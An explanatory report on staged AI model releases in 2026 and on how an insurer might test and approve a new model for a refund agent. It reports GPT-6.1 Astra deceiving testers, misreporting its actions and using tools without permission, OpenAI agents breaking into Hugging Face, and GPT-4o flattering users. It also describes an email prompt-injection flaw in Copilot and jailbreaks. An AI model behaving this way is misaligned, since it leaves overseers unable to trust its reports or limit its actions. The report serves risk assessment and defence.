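In a *staged release*, a developer gives a model to one group of users and examines what happens before deciding whether to admit the next. No practical test can rule out very rare failures, so some will first appear in real use. They do less damage if only a few thousand people have the model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released their most capable models in stages and held models back. Neither company published a numerical threshold that a held-back model had to meet.

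### Why start with a small group?

Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, and the developer needs ten reports to recognise the problem and then a week to repair it. In a preview with 10,000 conversations a day, the bad advice appears about once a day. The developer recognises the problem after ten days, and about 17 people have received the advice before it is repaired. In a full release with 10 million conversations a day, ten cases occur within 15 minutes, but another 7,000 people receive the advice during the week of repair. A rollback could cut that number if the previous version is still running and doesn't have the same fault.

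The preview is much worse at finding rarer failures. If the advice appears once in 10 million conversations, the preview would take 1,000 days on average to produce one case, while the full release would produce one a day.

Staged access can also give defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever gets it first, so a developer may start with the firms that maintain widely used software. Their head start lasts only until another company releases a comparable model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

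Before each stage, the developer must settle who gets access, what to measure, who decides on the next step and what would stop the release. The table shows one possible plan.

| Who has access | What the developer measures | Who decides on the next stage | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Actions beyond the task, false accounts of work done | A safety team with no stake in the launch date | An unauthorised action on an outside system |
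| Hired experts and government institutes | Hours and money needed to break the safeguards | The safety team, after reading the testers' own report | A universal jailbreak |
| Selected customers | Failures in real work, legitimate requests blocked | Senior managers, using limits they wrote beforehand | A serious failure that nobody can yet repair |
| All customers | Failure rates compared with the previous model | The team on call | A rate above the limit, which triggers a rollback |

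Developers can easily explain away a warning if they have no written rule for when to stop a release. For example, OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts.

### The GPT-2 release of 2019

The best-known early staged release was that of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI and its research partners used the months between releases to study possible misuse and ways of detecting machine-written text.

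By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have prevented it, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Two graduate students had also published their own replica of the full model in August, and after that OpenAI's delay did little to stop anyone determined to get such a model.

OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, so it could not undo any stage of the release. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can cut access back to a smaller group if something goes wrong.

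### Five access decisions in 2026

The five cases below differ in who got access first and in how clearly the developer explained what would widen it.

| Model | Who got access | Stated condition for wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Better safeguards against misuse, with no figure |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Everyone for Fable 5; approved partners for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards | Approval by Anthropic for Mythos 5, with no public pass mark |
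| GPT-5.6 | Users of a limited preview, then the public | Apparently none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying users; a small group of testers for the strongest cyber functions | A published risk level explains the restriction, but no figure determines when it ends |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI | Staying within the authorised task and reporting honestly, with no figure |

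A developer that holds a model back can lose some of its lead over competitors. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the software blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

In June, Anthropic began selling one underlying model in two forms, an approach called *tiered access*. Unlike a stage, which is supposed to end, a tier can be permanent. A security company that tests its clients' networks may need a model that will write an exploit, while the insurer's claims staff will never need one. Tiers let both use a capable model without waiting for a single set of safeguards that suits everyone. They also create two more openings for attackers, who can steal an approved partner's account or try to break the classifiers on the public version. The government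 probably suspended Fable 5 because of the second risk.

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its safety framework. OpenAI restricted particular functions of the model, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This restriction has almost no effect on an insurer that wants help with letters and claims.

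OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, announcing on 28 September that it would not launch the model in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that it could use outside tools or services without asking, even when this might be unsafe.

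OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Developers want an agent to stay within its instructions and also to avoid "laziness", which means giving up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. At the insurer, a persistent agent that cannot open a claimant's file might helpfully try a second search, but it might also misuse a colleague's password.

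Jain said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no figure for that bar. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether Astra met the same bar or a lower one.

### What did Anthropic delay in November 2026?

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. His follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for US legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

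Press accounts disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), despite its headline, reports that Anthropic had pushed back the model's training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly treats the release pause and the training delay as separate.

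| Measure | What it applies to | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Later start to pre-training, the first phase of training | The next-generation model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Pause in general release | New frontier models, which Anthropic did not name | Until the classifiers against misuse are good enough |
| Delay to full internal deployment | One frontier model, also unnamed | While Anthropic tested it further and strengthened monitoring |
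| Wait before use in research to improve AI capabilities | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days after training |

The six-week delay therefore applies to a model that Anthropic has not yet begun to pre-train. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept access to all current models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expects it to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

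Anthropic is using the delay to make its weights harder to steal and to improve the next model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

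The pause in general release matters more to a buyer. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as Johnson quotes the essay. This is a real condition for release, and Anthropic evidently applied it, but the company did not say what the standard was or how far short the classifiers fell.

### Why wait before using a model inside the company?

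A model's first users are usually the developer's own staff, who use it partly to build the next model. An unnoticed fault in the model could carry over into its successor's code or training data. The model could also speed up development until people no longer have time to check the work. According to WPXI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

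Holding back the public release does not reduce this risk if staff can use the model freely. Anthropic's 14-day wait is meant to help, but it exempts research on safety, security and alignment, and it is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he says that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

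Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, as an optimistic case, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six of the 60-to-90-day waits Amodei recommends for legislation would add 360 to 540 days. Two weeks is probably enough to finish a set of planned tests, but too short to learn much from how a model behaves over months of internal work.

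Outsiders also have trouble checking these measures. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pre-training or will see the day it starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. The 14-day rule isn't backed by a comparable legal risk, and Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work.

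### How firmly do the developers' frameworks bind them?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a framework for handling models that could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create new ways of causing severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

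Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite that safety framework after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists critical capability levels in areas such as cyberattacks. When a model reaches one, Google prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of Google's own governance bodies must accept the argument before general release, so the company both writes and judges the case.

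Anthropic loosened its promises in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relies on published risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The November delays show that Anthropic will still hold models back voluntarily, but customers can't rely on it doing so again.

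A roadmap goal also differs from a release condition. In February, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. The goal was specific and had a deadline, but the roadmap did not make any model's release depend on it.

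A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A buyer should check which document contains the promise that matters to it, because the state may be able to enforce only one of them. Thezvi also doubts that required risk reports would be hard to game.

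Amodei's proposed legislation would go further by requiring government agencies or licensed outside organisations to test frontier models. Regulators could block a commercial release, or even internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Until such a law exists, employees of the company that wants to sell a model usually decide whether it has passed.

### What can a selected group miss?

A preview may include too few people, or people too unlike later users, to find the problems that the public will find. Suppose one ordinary user in 10,000 would find a particular jailbreak. A preview with 200 such users would have about a 2% chance of finding it, while a release to 100,000 would almost certainly find it. If the 200 are experts and each has a 1% chance, the preview's chance rises to 87%. Expert users can therefore make up for much of a preview's smaller size, at least for the kinds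 of attack they think of trying.

Anthropic tested a similar idea with software. It compared an automated attack system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026, and concluded that the system had met the company's roadmap goal. If that is right, a developer can get much of the benefit of several hundred outside attackers before release. But the result is Anthropic's own assessment and covers only one kind of safeguard, so it doesn't justify closing the bounty.

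Fable 5's launch illustrates the risk of relying on experts alone. Experts spent thousands of hours attacking the model before launch, but the dispute over Amazon's technique still arose three days after it. However, that technique was much narrower than what the testers had mainly been looking for.

Preview users also do different work. An organisation that gets early access to find software flaws won't discover that the model misreads dates on claim forms. The insurer would learn more from a preview with one other insurer than from one with 50 security firms.

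### Unequal access and the cost of delay

Organisations with early access gain an advantage over those that have to wait. A large bank can repair its software while a small insurer, which may run similar software, remains exposed. Developers could reduce this gap by choosing organisations whose repairs protect many others, such as the maintainers of widely used free software, and by requiring participants to share what they find. The gap between the developer and everyone else is harder to close, because the developer can use a model it hasn't released to the public to help build the next one.

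Delay also harms users. If GPT-6.2 Astra makes fewer mistakes than the model it replaces, each week of delay keeps customers on the model that makes more. Similarly, an insurer waiting for a model that better resists hostile instructions remains more vulnerable to them in the meantime.

Commercial pressure can make a company cut a stage short. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The blog also notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and that the products customers were already paying for arrived on schedule. The timing suggests commercial pressure, but it would be the same if the models had simply passed their tests.

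There is some evidence in the other direction. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its developer conference, when a new model to show would have been especially useful. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher on the day it announced its delays. That rise makes it harder to argue that a company cannot afford a six-week delay, but it doesn't show that investors reward caution, because a stock-market index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy.

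### The case for releasing early and widely

Supporters of early, broad release argue that real use is the best test available. More users bring more kinds of work, more languages and more attackers, so the developer learns about failures sooner. If it releases small improvements often, new faults are easier to trace to their causes. Schools, employers and software firms also get time to adapt while models are still relatively weak, and providers get time to repair jailbreaks.

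These arguments are strongest when a failure does limited harm and the developer can undo the release. If the insurer's assistant starts writing rude letters, wide use will expose the problem quickly and a rollback will end it. The arguments are much weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital, since withdrawing the model afterwards would not undo the attack. They are also weak for published weights.

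A developer can combine the two approaches by releasing ordinary functions widely and restricting dangerous ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. This works only as well as the classifiers that distinguish ordinary functions from dangerous ones, which is presumably why Anthropic paused releases when it found its own classifiers inadequate.

There is some evidence that stages catch failures, but not much. Internal testing stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it, and Anthropic's checks found classifiers that were not ready. Both cases show the value of testing before release, with someone in charge who is willing to hold a release back, but they don't show that a small group of outside users catches much more. The limited trial of GPT-4o with real users missed the model's flattery, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the fault in its June 2025 o4-mini update only after deployment.

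To show what a preview adds, a developer would have to publish the failures it found at each stage, how serious they were, and which appeared only after general release. With that data from several launches, outsiders could work out whether previews expose serious faults or mostly delay their discovery.

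## What should an enterprise require before making a model its default?

When a developer makes a model available to all its customers, each customer still has to decide whether to use it by default. The developer has tested the model, but not with that customer's instructions, data and tools. An enterprise should therefore approve a model for a particular use, after comparing it with the model it would replace.

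One example is the insurer's customer-service agent, which answers questions about policies, looks up the customer's account and can refund part of a premium, for instance when someone cancels halfway through the year. It handles 2,000 conversations a day, and about 400 of them involve a refund request. (All figures for this agent are invented.) The insurer is considering a new model to replace the one that has run the agent for a year.

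### Approving a use

The same model could write meeting notes, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, and issue refunds, where a mistake costs money. *RADE* therefore proposes judging the whole deployment, including the documents, tools, checks and people around the model. A support assistant might be allowed to draft an explanation of a refund but need a separate check before paying the refund.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, has reached a similar view. In November 2026 it gave its examiners a framework for AI. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the OCC warns that a simple agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

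The insurer's approval should name the model snapshot, the system prompt, the tools, the data the agent may read and the largest refund it may pay. If the insurer later wants the agent to cancel policies too, that change needs a new approval.

The approval should also name the current model, because rejecting a flawed new model usually means keeping an old one that has flaws too. If the current model gets 1% of refunds wrong, a new one that gets 0.5% wrong is an improvement. But for the worst failures, such as disclosing a customer's medical details, being no worse than the current model is not enough.

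### Why default status needs more evidence

A trial in which staff may choose the new model tends to make it look more reliable than it will be as the default. Staff pick tasks they expect it to handle, read its answers carefully and switch back when it does badly. Suppose the model fails in 0.2% of routine conversations and 3% of unusual ones, and one conversation in five is unusual. Volunteers who use it only for routine work will see a failure rate of 0.2%. Once it is the default, the rate will be 0.76%, nearly four times as high.

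The default also applies to automated jobs that were never in the trial. Tetrate, whose software can choose a model for each request, says its customers try this with one team first. They make it their default only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). That is a sensible start, but the insurer would still have to test the default on its other teams' work.

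### Six gates

The insurer can gather evidence in stages, starting with the tests that take the least effort and giving customers the new model only after it has passed them.

| Gate | Evidence | Pass condition | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and a pinned version | Snapshot identifier, safety results, retirement date, contract | The insurer knows what it is testing and will receive notice of changes | The provider can replace the model without notice |
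| Replay | 2,000 past conversations, run on both models | Refund decisions at least as accurate as the current model's | A severe failure, or a decline that nobody can fix |
| Attack tests | Adaptive attacks on a copy of the whole agent, with the effort recorded | No payment above the limit and no disclosure within the agreed effort | Either of these happens |
| Shadow run | Two weeks of live requests, with the new model's outputs unused | Errors within the limits set for each severity | A severe failure, or a serious error rate above its limit |
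| Canary release | 5%, then 25%, of real conversations | Complaints and corrections within a margin set beforehand | A breach of that margin, which triggers a rollback |
| Default status | All earlier results, plus a rehearsed rollback | A named manager approves it until a fixed date | A severe failure, an untested change or an expired approval |

After a stop, the insurer could rewrite the system prompt and start again from the replay. But if it keeps adjusting the prompt until the same 2,000 conversations come out right, it will have fitted the prompt to those conversations, so it should keep some of them back for a final test.

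*Documents and a pinned version.* Pinning a version means naming one snapshot instead of an alias. The provider can still change classifiers and other parts of the service, so the contract matters too. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports the law firm Polsinelli's advice that banks consider contract terms on notice of material changes and incidents, audit rights, and liability for errors that harm customers. Without such terms, an existing supplier may switch the underlying model under a contract written before it offered AI.

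The insurer should also turn off automatic upgrades, since Microsoft may give only two weeks' notice of a new default version on its cloud. The insurer's gates take about 15 weeks: one for documents, two each for the replay, attack tests and shadow run, four for the canary release, and four more for late complaints to arrive. An automatic upgrade could give customers the new version before the replay is finished.

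### Replay and the drift statistic

In the replay, the insurer gives both models the same past conversations and calculates D, the drift statistic from *RADE*. D is the share of conversations whose outcome differs between the two models. This agent's possible outcomes are answering a question, paying a refund, declining one and passing the customer to a person. Suppose 90 of the 2,000 conversations end differently, so D is 4.5%. Two runs of the current model differ on only 30, so chance alone probably does not explain the change.

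Of those 90 conversations, 40 change from declined to refunded, 35 from refunded to declined, and 15 from an answer by the model to a handoff to a person. The total number of refunds rises by only five, so a manager who compared only the totals would miss that the decision was reversed in 75 conversations. Staff can read all 90 in a day or so and judge which model was right.

D does not count changes within an outcome. For example, both models may pay a refund, but the new one may pay $480 instead of $48, or both may answer a question about cancelling, but the new one may invent a fee. D also does not count mistakes that both models make, and it gives a needless handover the same weight as a wrongful payment.

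The insurer therefore needs other checks. Ordinary software can check every refund amount, because the correct amount depends on the premium, the dates and the policy terms. People or a tested grader must check the written answers. If staff read 300 answers from conversations with unchanged outcomes and find no serious error, then by the rule of three, the rate of serious errors among such answers could still be as high as 1%.

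### Attacking the whole application

A model that resists hostile messages in a chat window may still be vulnerable when it reads attachments and customer records. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that meant a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. The same kind of attack that makes a chatbot produce misleading text can make an agent with tools take an unauthorised action.

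The insurer's testers should attack a complete copy of the agent, set up with invented customers and a refund tool that moves no money. They should test every route by which an outsider's text can reach the model, and record the hours and money they spend.

Enterprises should also test what happens if an attack succeeds. A tester can send the payment system a $5,000 refund order directly, as if someone had already fooled the model. If the payment system rejects the order, that protection does not depend on the model, so the insurer has to repeat the test only when it changes the payment system or the agent's permissions.

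### Shadow runs

In a *shadow run*, the new model receives a copy of each live request while the current model continues to serve the customer. The insurer records what the new model would have done. The new model's refund tool has to be a dummy, or customers might be paid twice.

A shadow run tests the new model on current requests, filters and traffic, whereas a replay uses old conversations. A two-week run would cover 28,000 conversations, including about 5,600 refund requests. If software checks every refund decision and finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 0.05%.

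The customer sees only the current model's replies, so if the new model would have asked a different question, nobody learns how the customer would have answered. The run therefore tests single steps better than whole conversations. It also adds the cost of a second model and may send personal data to another provider, which the insurer's privacy staff must approve first.

### Canary releases

In a *canary release*, a firm sends a small share of real traffic to the new version and watches how it performs before sending more. The insurer should assign customers to the two models at random and keep each customer on the same model. It should compare the models over the same weeks, because failure rates can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

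At 5% of traffic, the new model would handle about 20 refund requests a day. A fault that affected one in 20 of them would have a 95% chance of appearing within three days. A 5% canary is therefore good at catching major failures but slow to reveal moderate ones.

Suppose customers successfully challenge 1% of the current model's refund decisions, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. With 5% of traffic, the new model would have to handle about 1,600 refund requests, which would take 79 days. With 25%, it would need about 1,800 because fewer requests would go to the current model for comparison, but this would take only 18 days. A week at 5% followed by three weeks at 25% is therefore a better plan than a month at 5%.

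Some customers will notice a wrong decision only when they see their next bank statement. The insurer's staff can check a sample of declined refunds immediately, but the insurer should also wait for late complaints before it moves everyone to the new model.

### Thresholds by severity

The insurer should write down its limits before it sees any results. The limits in this table are examples, and another firm could reasonably choose different ones.

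| Severity | Example | Limit before default status (illustrative) | Response in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Passes a simple question to a person | At most 2 percentage points more often than the current model | Review each month |
| Moderate | Refund wrong by $20 or less | Below 1% and no higher than the current model | Stop widening access |
| Serious | Refund wrong by more than $20, or an invented policy term | Upper bound of 0.1%, which takes 3,000 checked cases without a failure | Return to the previous model the same day |
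| Severe | Discloses another customer's data | None in any test, plus a control outside the model that prevents it | Stop the agent immediately |

Checking that a model meets these limits takes staff time. Reading 3,000 answers for invented policy terms would take 150 hours at three minutes each. The limits should also hold for each group of customers, as *RADE* recommends. If 5% of the insurer's customers write in Spanish, two weeks of shadow running would cover only 1,400 of their conversations. Even if none of those contained a serious failure, the upper bound on the serious failure rate for that group would be about 0.2%, so the insurer would need more Spanish test cases.

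For failures that have a price, *RADE* adds up the expected cost of a request:

cost = model + retries + staff review + sum of (chance of each failure × its damage)

Suppose the current model costs 5 cents per conversation and passes 10% of conversations to staff, at $6 each. In another 0.2%, it makes a refund error that costs $30 to fix. Excluding retries, the average total is 71 cents per conversation. The new model costs 8 cents, passes 6% to staff and makes refund errors equally often, for a total of 50 cents. It is cheaper overall despite its higher price, provided it resolved the extra conversations it kept.

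The sum excludes severe failures, which have fixed limits instead. If the new model disclosed a customer's record during testing, the saving of 21 cents would not count in its favour. The framework is conceptual and has not been trialled. A firm can still get the answer it wants by choosing convenient prices, so *RADE* recommends that operators publish their limits and reasons, and that they do not set the limits alone.

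### Conditional use when test evidence is thin

Limits on the agent's actions can make up for some missing test evidence. At the 5% stage, the new model would handle about 20 refund requests a day. If the average refund is $60, it would pay out at most about $1,200 on a normal day. The insurer could let it pay refunds of up to $100 without approval, with limits of one per customer per month and $2,000 a day in total.

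The insurer could then wrongly pay out at most $2,000 a day, no matter how often the model failed or how clever an attacker was. As long as the payment system enforces that limit, the insurer can rely on it without knowing the failure rate. It can raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

Refunds above $100 would go to a person. If one refund request in ten is that large, staff would have 40 a day to review at full traffic, which would take a little over three hours at five minutes each. Human approval is weaker protection than a hard limit because people, including experts, tend to trust automated suggestions. Reviewers should see the account record and the amount calculated by ordinary software, since a summary written by the model may repeat its mistake. The insurer can plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

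A spending limit doesn't protect data. Even if the shadow run produced no disclosures in 28,000 conversations, there could still be about 78 disclosures a year at full traffic. More testing would reduce that uncertainty slowly. The insurer can instead build the lookup tool to return only the logged-in customer's record. For invented fees and policy terms, it can restrict the agent to approved wording and pass other questions to staff. Where it can't build such a control, limited evidence is a good reason to keep the current model.

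### Rollback, fallback and renewal

A rollback sends traffic back to the previous model, but it doesn't refund customers or correct letters already sent. The insurer also has to find and compensate the customers affected. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the work is complete. The insurer can do this only if the logs show which model handled each conversation.

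A rollback also requires the provider to keep serving the old snapshot. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that access can end within hours. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* suggests that firms relying on one model consider a mix of new, older and open-weight models. Joanna Chen, chief information security officer of the password manager Dashlane, recommends building systems that let companies switch models.

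An untested fallback may cause more harm than a short outage. The insurer could keep a second provider's model ready to answer questions, with the refund tool turned off, and send refund requests to staff. At five minutes each, 400 requests a day would take 33 hours of staff time, so the insurer should decide beforehand which customers can wait.

Default status should expire, perhaps after six months, unless someone renews it using recent results. Without an expiry date, a model can remain the default only because nobody has looked at the setting.

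### How hard is it to switch?

In VentureBeat's October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a production system in the past year while keeping the surrounding application. Of those, 70% said the swap had taken a few weeks or more of engineering work beyond changing the model, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% said it had taken almost no effort.

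For 55% of the companies that had switched models, the replacement did at least as well as its predecessor. The other 45% either saw performance fall and had to rework the application, or returned to the old model. Marshall does not report how many of these cases involved safety, and the survey had no question about which parts needed rework. The results do show that companies sometimes need a rollback plan.

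Companies often tailor prompts and tools to one model. Box, which sells document storage, now tests models together with the code that gives them instructions and tools, because its chief technology officer, Ben Kus, expects that code to affect results more than the choice among leading models. PayPal decided to do less *fine-tuning* (further training a model on a company's own examples), partly because it has to be repeated for each new model.

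The insurer's 15 weeks of gates also take longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The insurer could save two weeks by running the attack tests and the shadow run at the same time, but it still could not evaluate every release properly. It would do better to consider one or two upgrades a year and make an exception when a new version fixes a fault that matters to it.

### How two US regimes approve changes

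The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* calls for three documents. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks.

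Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device stays within its intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and the FDA can take legal action, including seizure, against a manufacturer that departs from the plan. The FDA issued the current edition in August 2025. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a plan should also include checks that a change has not worsened characteristics it was not meant to affect, and criteria for rolling it back.

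US banks validate their own models and do not need a regulator's approval for each one. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), calls for more rigorous validation for more important uses, generally before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, a bank can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely, much as the insurer does during conditional use. The guidance also covers models bought from suppliers, and calls for reviewers with enough independence and standing to force changes.

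The guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's November framework partly fills that gap for the banks the OCC supervises. It sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, with real-time credit decisions in the highest and messages an agent sends to customers in the second highest. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's warning that validating a system once may not be enough when updates, prompts or suppliers can change its behaviour. The framework guides examiners and sets no new requirements or pass marks.

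Neither regime covers the insurer's agent, but the insurer can borrow from both. The FDA's approach makes it hard to lower the standard after seeing a disappointing result. But it suits a manufacturer that controls its own updates, and the insurer can't describe in advance a model its provider hasn't announced. The banking approach works better for bought models and unexpected changes, but it largely lets a bank set its own standard.

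A reasonable combination would be for the insurer to write its own change plan. Small edits to the system prompt would need only a replay, a new snapshot would go through every gate, and a new tool would need a new approval. Someone who does not benefit from an early launch would decide whether each change had met the criteria.

### Waiting some months or waiting for named evidence

A simpler rule is to wait three months after every release. This costs little, requires no expertise and avoids many faults that other users find early. A firm following it would have avoided the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI began to roll back within three days, and the suspension of Fable 5.

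The rule works less well when models change quickly. Three months after GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for more than two weeks. A firm that restarted the three-month period with every new version might never switch. Fable 5 kept its name, but during its first three months Anthropic added a cyber classifier and loosened the biology one, so some early reports were out of date.

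The insurer also can't learn from other customers' experience that a model misreads the insurer's own cancellation terms. And if every firm waited, there would be less experience to learn from.

Under the alternative rule, the insurer lists the evidence it needs and switches models once it has that evidence. For the refund agent, it might require 3,000 checked refund decisions without a serious error, 40 hours of attacks by experts without a payment above the limit, and the provider's confirmation that its current classifiers cover the chosen snapshot. That could take five weeks, or the model might never qualify.

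This rule requires more staff and better test cases, and it can miss failures that nobody anticipated. Waiting can reveal some of them, because attackers and other customers keep trying new things. The insurer can therefore require a minimum wait if it can say what the wait is for, such as four weeks to catch late complaints or enough time to cover one busy renewal season. The insurer also needs a deadline based on when the current model retires. If the evidence is still missing by then, it can switch to the new model with the refund tool turned off or choose another model.

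Requiring named evidence is the better rule for the refund agent. A small firm choosing a model to tidy up meeting notes, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, could reasonably wait a few weeks, read what others have found and switch.
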